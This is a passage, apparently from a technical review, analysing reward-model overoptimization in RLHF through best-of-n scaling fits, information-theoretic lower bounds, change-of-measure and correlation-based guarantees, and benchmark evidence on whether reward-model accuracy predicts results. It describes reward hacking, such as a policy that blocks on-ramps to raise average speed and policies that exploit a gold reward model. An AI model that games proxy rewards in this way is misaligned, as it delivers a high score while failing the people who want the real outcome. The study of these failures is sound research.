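The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies under both methods. For the 0.6B proxy the two functions fitted about equally well, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better. The abstract's R² range of 97% to 99% leaves out the noisy settings, where R² was between 94.7% and 96.3%.

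### What the fits can distinguish

Ten data points between M = 600 and M = 300,000 are hardly enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M. Over that range log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a linear function of it. If the peaks followed √(log M) exactly, a straight line in log M would still fit them with an R² of about 0.998. Real peaks are also noisy, so the good fit of √(log M) mostly confirms that peak gold reward grows very slowly with data.

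The larger proxies did separate log M from √(log M), but this may be because sampling stopped at n = 8,192. All four functions fit the 4B proxy worse than the 0.6B proxy, and the fit worsens most for the fastest-growing functions. This suggests that the 4B peaks level off even faster than √(log M) predicts. The sampling limit could produce this effect. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies peak at larger n, so the curve for a large proxy trained on a lot of data may still be rising at the limit. Its observed peak would then be too low, which would make the peaks seem to level off and favor √(log M) over log M. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves only for the 0.6B proxy, so their plots don't show whether the 4B curves peak before the limit.

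A small admissible share p could also make the peaks level off faster, because √(log(pM)) curves more than √(log M). The fits don't include p, and the free intercept a absorbs some of its effect.

The ten points are also not independent, because every proxy starts from the same weights and each update uses 600 comparisons in a fixed order. The proxy with M = 4,800 is therefore the same as a longer run stopped after eight updates. The significance tests compare prompts, so they do not measure how much the peaks would vary if the data came in a different order. At M = 600 the proxy has seen two prompts and had one update, so the low end of the curve reflects both too little data and too little training. Gao and colleagues separated these effects by making repeated passes over the data.

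The observed peaks are also too high on average, because Aouad and colleagues picked the best n on the same 128 prompts they used to measure the gain. With this many prompts, the bias is probably small.

The agreement with the theory is surprising, because the proxies gained by generalizing from one answer to similar ones, and the theory leaves this out. In the selection model, a comparison gives information only about the answers it includes. The test prompts were new, so their answers were almost certainly absent from the training data, and the model would predict no gain. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough stand-in for generalization, but they have no way of measuring it. Their gold rewards were also skewed, not normal, so the growth does not seem to depend on exact normality.

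Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not its position, so they did not test the most practical claim, that K should grow like log(pM). Under best-of-n, K grows like log n, so the best n should grow in proportion to M. It should increase 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, or about 22-fold if the limit is log(p√M). They also trained no policies with reinforcement learning, and best-of-n and tilting are too similar for their agreement to be a strong robustness check.

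### Why the gold reward in this model never falls

The proxy in the proof is the posterior mean, which is the expected gold reward of an answer given all the comparisons. The admissible set contains no information about rewards, so the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward for every informed policy. The reward error X therefore averages 0 however hard the policy optimizes. A larger budget can raise the average proxy reward but not lower it, so the same is true of the average gold reward. Both stop rising once the policy always picks the answer with the highest posterior mean.

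The curve therefore rises and then levels off. In the case Aouad and colleagues prove, letting the budget grow faster than log(pM) has no further effect, although they warn that it risks overoptimization. They also present their bounds as explaining the square-root law that Gao and colleagues measured, but the bounds cover only its rise.

Training a reward model finds one set of weights that fits the comparisons well, whereas a posterior mean averages over all the rewards that would fit them. The trained model can therefore give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in the data, where a posterior mean would pull the score toward the average. The selection model leaves out this error, so it describes the highest gold reward that the data allow but is of little use for predicting how a particular proxy behaves past its peak.

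### When optimization ends below the starting point

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyze a similar selection problem, and in their model strong optimization does end badly. They consider an agent whose policies lead to outcomes, each with an independent true reward. The agent knows which outcomes it can reach, but it has only a proxy for their rewards. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), a share q of outcomes is safe, and the agent can reach any given outcome with probability a. To keep the average true reward at v or above, for a v greater than q, the proxy must carry at least

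(1/a) · [ v·log₂(v/q) + (1−v)·log₂((1−v)/(1−q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket measures how hard it is to find a safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because most safe outcomes are out of reach, so the proxy must identify many of them. With q = 0.01, v = 0.5 and a = one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons.

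The probability a plays the same role as p in Aouad and colleagues' model. In both models, the data start to help only when the number of comparisons is large relative to 1/a or 1/p. The theorem also covers posterior-mean proxies, because replacing any proxy with its posterior mean never lowers the value the agent achieves. The choice of proxy therefore does not explain the difference between the two models.

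Aouad and colleagues assume that the base policy earns μ, the average reward of a random answer, so an optimizer with a useless proxy does no worse than the base policy. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that an uninformed policy does much better than a typical reachable outcome. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot pursuing a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and most such arrangements are bad for people. Under this assumption, an optimizer with too little information gives up a good starting point for something close to an average outcome.

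On average, the posterior-mean proxy correctly estimates the reward of the optimized policy but underestimates the reward of the uninformed policy. It scores an outcome as average unless the data indicate otherwise, and it doesn't account for the evidence that ordinary behavior leads to good outcomes. This underestimate disappears as optimization proceeds, so the average reward error rises from a negative value to zero.

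A small example gives the same result for best-of-n. Suppose the base policy has 10 common answers, each with probability 0.099 and gold reward 1, and 1,000 rare answers, each with probability 0.00001 and gold reward 0. The proxy ranks the 1,010 answers almost at random.

| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |

Each bad answer is rare, but there are a hundred times as many bad answers as good ones, so a bad answer almost certainly has the highest proxy score. This may be why error and quality are dependent, which Kwa and colleagues suspected but could not explain. Good answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other and so get similar scores, while bad answers differ in many ways, and each kind of bad answer is another chance for a large error. If this is right, among answers with equal proxy scores, those with a lower probability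 under the base policy should have lower gold rewards. If rarity and quality are unrelated, the model of Aouad and colleagues is the better one to use.

The huge data requirement depends on the assumption that rewards are independent between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups with equal rewards, and argue that the requirement hardly changes, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if the groups are broad enough that the agent can nearly always reach some member of each, then a is close to 1, and the requirement in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues' proxies, trained on at most 1,000 prompts, improved answers to new ones, so some broad groups seem to exist for ordinary questions. These results are weaker evidence about agents that can reach outcomes unlike any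 in their training data.

Marklund and colleagues also show that light optimization can help. They tilt the uninformed policy toward the proxy with strength λ and prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying at most that many bits raises the true reward above its starting value at some λ > 0. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise. By the covariance rule for tilting, the slope of the true reward at λ = 0 is that multiple times the average variance of the true reward across the uninformed policies. The slope is positive as long as some of these policies are sometimes better than others.

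Under the two theorems, reward rises with light optimization and can end below its starting point with strong optimization. The theorems do not determine the location or height of the peak, or whether the curve resembles a parabola or the d·log d law.

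## What accuracy on held-out comparisons can guarantee

Held-out comparisons measure the reward error X on answers from the base policy or similar models, but optimization moves the policy away from those answers. A bound on the error under the base policy still implies a bound after optimization, but a much looser one. Under strong optimization, this looser bound does not rule out any of the gold curves described so far.

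### A bound on the error before optimization

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a typical in-distribution bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of D known features of an answer, such as the last-layer activations of a pretrained language model. A developer fits the weights to M comparisons with Bradley–Terry labels by minimizing the usual logistic loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights then satisfy

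root-mean-square error of the score differences ≤ C · √((D + log(1/δ))/M),

where the average runs over the compared pairs. If each pair consists of two independent answers from the base policy, the mean squared error of the differences is twice the variance of X for a given prompt. The bound therefore also limits the error on single answers, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects no choice.

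The factor C grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. An excellent answer almost always beats a terrible one, so comparing them gives little information about how much better it is. For rewards between −3 and 3, this effect alone multiplies the bound by about 22. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and this rate is more useful than the constant.

### What happens to the bound under optimization

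Let ε be the root-mean-square value of X over the base policy's answers, with X shifted to average 0. The average error under another policy π is the base policy's average of X·(π/π0). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average X under π ≤ ε · √(1 + chi-squared divergence of π from π0).

This step is called a change of measure. For best-of-n, substituting the chi-squared value computed earlier makes the square root n/√(2n−1), which is roughly √(n/2). The gold gain is at least the proxy gain minus ε times this factor. The following table assumes ε = 0.3 and normal proxy scores with standard deviation 1.

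| n | Multiplier | Largest average error | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 1.77 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.13 | 2.51 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 6.71 | 3.24 | none |

An error of 0.3 is small. If the error were normal and independent of quality, this proxy would order about 90% of pairs correctly. Even so, the guaranteed lower bound in the last column falls to zero at an n of about 150. The bound rises and falls like a gold curve, but the real curve can keep rising far above it. The bound falls because the multiplier on the error grows like √(n/2), while the highest of n normal proxy scores grows only like √(2·log n).

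Since ε shrinks like √(D/M), the largest average error is of order √(nD/M), which stays small only while n is much smaller than M/D. The safe n therefore grows in proportion to M. With D = 4,096 features and M = 90,000 comparisons, M/D is about 22. The best n in the selection model of Aouad and colleagues also grows in proportion to M, although the two arguments have little else in common.

### A defect that held-out accuracy misses

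The guarantee is weak because a proxy can order almost all pairs correctly and still give terrible answers very high scores. Suppose the proxy is perfect (U = V) on 99.9% of the base policy's answers, whose gold rewards are standard normal. The other 0.1% have V = −5, but the proxy scores them 5, higher than almost any other answer. It can misorder a pair only if the pair contains one of these bad answers, so its accuracy is about 99.8%.

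A second proxy has normal noise on every answer and orders only 80% of pairs correctly. Its correlation with the gold reward is 0.81.

| n | Chance that the first proxy picks a terrible answer | Gold reward, 99.8% accurate proxy | Gold reward, 80% accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 | 2.62 |

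With the first proxy, gold reward peaks near n = 50 and falls below the base policy's average before n = 500. With the second, it rises throughout. A third proxy with tiny normal noise could match the first one's 99.8% accuracy, and gold reward would reach 3.24 at n = 1,000. Equally accurate proxies can therefore produce opposite curves, and a much less accurate proxy can be far safer to optimize.

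The change-of-measure bound is almost exact here. The first proxy has ε = 0.32, so the bound on its average error at n = 1,000 is 7.1, and the actual average error is 6.3. For any n, a proxy that errs by ε·√n on one answer in n has an average error of about 0.63·ε·√n, or 90% of the bound. So no substantially better bound can follow from ε alone.

The defect would be hard to detect with an ordinary test set. It reduces accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, but an accuracy of 75% measured on 10,000 human-labeled pairs has a standard error of 0.43 points, about twice as large. The logistic loss is a little more sensitive because it penalizes confident mistakes, but the defect increases it by only about 0.01.

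A large training set would help. About 180 of 90,000 comparisons would include a terrible answer, and a flexible reward model could learn from them. But a defect that affects 1 answer in 100,000 would appear in only about two of them. At n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried, best-of-n would still pick the defective answer about 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce it even more often, because it can make a rare answer common.

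### Why more comparisons may not help

In the example, the data are random answers from the base policy. If the comparisons don't include some answers, fully optimizing the fitted reward can fail no matter how much data there is.

Suppose answer A is the best, and M − 1 of the M comparisons are between A and a worse answer B. The last is between A and an answer C whose gold reward is 1 point below A's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins with probability 27%. If C wins, nothing else in the data limits its score, so the fit raises it as high as the reward model allows. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer then picks C, so its average loss is at least 0.27 for every M. The in-distribution bound still holds, because only one comparison in M has a large error.

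Zhu and colleagues prove such a result for a problem with four possible answers, where the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one. If the developer compared every answer in a fixed share of the data, the estimates would converge and the loss would vanish. The loss therefore persists only when some answers' share of the comparisons is zero or shrinks as the data grow.

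Their remedy is pessimism. The developer finds all the weights that are consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level, scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these weights, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, one comparison leaves C's reward almost unknown, so C gets a low score and the chosen policy picks A.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most the in-distribution bound times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is small if the comparisons vary along the features that distinguish the best answers. The data don't have to cover bad answers, because pessimism keeps the policy away from unfamiliar answers. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

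For neural networks, the set of weights consistent with the data is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the base policy serves the same purpose. The experiments by Gao and colleagues give this little support, because their KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise gold reward at a given K.

Zhu and colleagues also cite those runs as evidence that the usual fit fails in practice. But their theorem concerns only the fully optimized policy, so it does not explain why gold reward initially rises or where it peaks.

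### The best n under a known average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze intermediate amounts of optimization as well as the endpoint. They assume that both rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, and that the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base policy is ε. They measure regret, the gap in gold reward between a good reference policy π* and the method under study. The difficulty of matching π* depends on its coverage coefficient, which is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. If π* is the base policy restricted to its best sixteenth of answers, the coefficient is 16.

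Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most

R · coverage / n + ε · √n.

The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of π*. The second term is the change-of-measure bound, and it grows. With R = 1, a coverage coefficient of 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound behaves like this:

| n | Risk of missing good answers | Risk from reward error | Bound on regret |
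|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 137 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the results covered so far, this comes closest to deriving a rise and fall from the average error alone. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable, because for each n some base policy, proxy and gold reward produce a regret of order ε·√n. But the worst case changes with n, so the curve for a single proxy need not follow the bound.

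The bound also has a different shape from the fitted parabola. Since log n is about d² + 1, the growing term increases like exp(d²/2) until it reaches R, after which the bound is useless. Gao and colleagues measured a much gentler fall in gold reward. The n that minimizes the bound is therefore a cautious choice, not a prediction of where the gold reward peaks.

Even with perfect tuning, best-of-n has worst-case regret of order ε^(2/3), whereas the theoretical limit for any method is of order ε. In the numerical example, these are 0.23 and 0.01, though the first figure leaves out constants. The gap nearly closes if π* never makes any answer much more likely than the base policy does. For the best-sixteenth example, the stronger bound is exp(−n/16) + ε·√n, which is about 0.1 at n = 75.

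Their alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter for caution:

1. It draws N answers and scores them with the proxy.
2. It gives each answer the weight max(0, U − u0)/τ, choosing the threshold u0 so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

The result approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength τ. That policy is the same linear reweighting above a threshold that the Rényi penalty of order 2 produces. With a suitable τ, the result's regret reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Gold reward can still fall a little with N if it starts above the guaranteed level. Finding the right τ requires ε and the coverage coefficient, which developers usually don't know.

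Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four open reward models. This table gives the percentage change in accuracy over the base policy on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on mathematics and chemistry exam questions (MMLU):

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MMLU, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
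| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so most of the differences between the methods could be chance. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best τ for each case but fixed n at 8,192. They expect little difference on these tasks because an answer is either right or wrong, and best-of-n is then close to the limit.

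In the top left result, accuracy on GSM8K with OASST dropped clearly below the base policy's. Error independent of quality cannot cause that, so this proxy's error depends on quality. OASST appears to be the same 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model whose scores Kwa and colleagues found close to normal, though they scored random tokens, not mathematics.

### A guarantee based on correlation

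The mean squared error depends on the scale of the scores. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from the correlation ρ between U and V under the base policy. They call a proxy hackable if fully optimizing it leads to a lower gold reward than the base policy's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under normal driving, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized policy blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows quickly while the cars on the ramps never get home.

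Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Their theorem then gives

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared) ].

To prove the bound, we write U as ρ·V + √(1 − ρ²)·W, where W is uncorrelated with V and has mean 0 and variance 1. By the change of measure, no policy can raise the average of W by more than the square root of the policy's chi-squared divergence. Solving for the average of V then gives the bound.

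A sharper version is available if the proxy gain is known. The density ratio π/π0 minus 1 has a part that varies in proportion to U, which accounts for the proxy gain, and a remainder. Only the remainder can hurt, so the gold gain is at least

ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(chi-squared − (proxy gain)²).

Some gold reward reaches this floor, so the correlation alone cannot give a higher one. With ρ = 0.8 and normal proxy scores, the two bounds compare as follows:

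| n | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Lowest possible gold gain | Gold gain if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | none | −0.33 | 1.66 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same point, just above n = 21. For larger n, a loss is possible even with a correlation of 0.8. In the worst case for n = 32, gold reward rises with the proxy score up to about the top 10% of answers, then falls steeply and is negative in the top 3%. In the jointly normal case, which has the same correlation under the base policy, gold reward rises with the proxy score throughout.

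For jointly normal rewards, a proxy with correlation ρ orders a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly, which is 79.5% when ρ = 0.8. Guaranteeing any gain at n = 1,000 would require a correlation of 0.989, or about 95% of pairs ordered correctly. Human labelers agree with each other much less often than that, so no accuracy on human comparisons could provide this guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model served as the gold reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and unpenalized training reduced the score to 9.16. With the best penalty strength, training reached 16.81 under a KL penalty and 16.94 under a chi-squared penalty. Both penalties clearly prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is within the noise, since the scores are medians of five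 runs and the standard deviation under the KL penalty was 0.27. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the gold reward model because they had found that a policy could exploit it too.

### Why equal loss went with similar gold reward

The worst cases above suggest that held-out performance should be a poor predictor of how a proxy behaves under optimization, but Gao and colleagues found weak evidence, mentioned earlier, that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust. The evidence is a plot of gold reward under best-of-1,000 sampling against held-out loss, for proxies of many sizes trained on different amounts of data.

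This does not contradict the worst-case bound, which allows for every possible pattern of errors, whereas these proxies probably had similar ones. They shared an architecture, a source of answers and a gold model. If proxies differ only in how much error they have and not in what kind, accuracy is enough to rank them. If the rewards are also jointly normal, accuracy determines the whole curve. Pair accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% then give gold gains of 1.91, 2.29 and 2.62 at n = 1,000.

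Gold-reward curves in real experiments rise and then fall, so normally distributed errors cannot fully explain them. The best-of-n law has two coefficients, and the reward model's loss could predict both only if they change together. They roughly did when Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, but much less cleanly when they varied the amount of data.

The plot also covers only one value of n. Two proxies could agree at n = 1,000 and diverge at 60,000, where best-of-n reaches answers that rarely appear in a thousand draws. The experiment also included no proxies with unusual defects.

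An assumption about the tails of the error would turn this regularity into a guarantee. If X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the average error at n = 1,000 is at most 3.4σ, instead of 22.4ε. For normal errors, σ and ε are equal, so this bound is more than six times tighter. But held-out pairs measure ε, while σ depends on the rarest and largest errors. For the 99.8% accurate proxy, ε is 0.32 and σ is 2.7, so the sub-Gaussian bound is worse than the one from ε.

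The adjustable error measure of Aminian and colleagues shows how much rare, large errors matter. It is (1/t)·log of the base policy's average of exp(t·X²), where t is the weight on large errors. For the same proxy, it is 0.1 as t approaches 0, 31 at t = 0.1, and 100 in the limit of large t. A sample of 1,000 random answers would typically include one of the terrible answers or none, so it would provide very little information about the second and third values.

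### Does accuracy predict results in practice?

Several groups have tested whether more accurate reward models give better results after optimization. The largest test is in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark where a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers that the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT gave to each problem, on seven sets of problems covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and factual questions. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

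This is good evidence that accuracy is useful under light optimization. But best-of-16 has a d of only 1.35 and an error multiplier of 2.9. In the example above, the 99.8% accurate proxy would pick a terrible answer only 1.6% of the time at n = 16. The experiment doesn't show whether the correlation persists at n = 1,000, where the worst cases differ far more from the typical ones.

Under PPO, accuracy predicted the policy's final quality much less well. *RewardBench 2* reports 17 training runs with different reward models, all starting from the same policy, which scored 54.1 on average over nine tasks. Very inaccurate reward models led to worse policies. But among reward models that had the same origin as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same final quality. Reward models built from a different version of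 Llama, or trained on other prompts, led to considerably worse policies. Some of these reward models had the highest benchmark scores but did not improve the policy.

The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the results show the peak of each curve but not any later fall. They attribute the poor results to the mismatch between reward model and policy. This is consistent with the coverage results, because training data taken from one model's answers contains few of the answers that another model gives.

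Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a different reason why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a training update depends on the differences between them. They prove that as the variance of the proxy scores shrinks, the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. Even a perfectly accurate reward model therefore trains the policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

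They also prove that a proxy can do better with an accuracy as low as 2/N, where N is the number of possible answers. That is the share of pairs that contain one particular answer, so the proxy could rank the best answer above all the others and put every other pair in the wrong order. This is the opposite of the defect described earlier, where nearly all pairs were in the right order but the top was wrong. In both cases, the result of strong optimization depends on the top of the ranking, while accuracy depends mostly on the rest.

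However, low variance in the scores can explain why an accurate reward model produced little improvement in a given training run, but not why gold reward fell. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the speed of training, but the set of exponentially tilted policies stays the same, and so does the curve of V against d. With a fixed KL penalty, smaller scores make the policy stop earlier on that curve. Low variance doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. That may be part of the reason accuracy predicted the best-of-16 results so much better than the PPO results.

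The smaller tests are mixed:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was the best of several predictors of human preference for the trained language models. A lower estimate of the score, which gives more weight to a reward model's weak areas, predicted better than its average.
- *ResponseRank* (2025) describes simulated robot and driving tasks in which a new training method generally made the reward models more accurate, and the policies trained on them also performed better on the true task.
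- *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95.
- *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on checked outputs of the policy improved its choice of image captions while lowering its benchmark accuracy.

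The *R-Align* result is weaker evidence against accuracy as a predictor than it appears, because the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. Over such a narrow range, noise in the training runs can easily hide a real relationship. The 113 models in *RewardBench 2* covered a much wider range. None of these tests measured a full gold curve, and only one used best-of-n with more than 100 reward models, so we cannot tell from them how well accuracy predicts the position of the peak.

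*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best samples from one's own policy. In the 0.1% example, this test is much more sensitive than one on random pairs. Among 1,000 random pairs, about two contain a terrible answer. If people instead compare 1,000 best-of-100 answers with fresh answers from the base policy, about 95 of the best-of-100 answers are terrible and lose. At the speed that Coste and colleagues reported, generating and scoring the 100,000 answers would take about six hours on one A100. The test covers only the amount of optimization it uses, so a defect on 1 answer in 100,000 would still go unnoticed.
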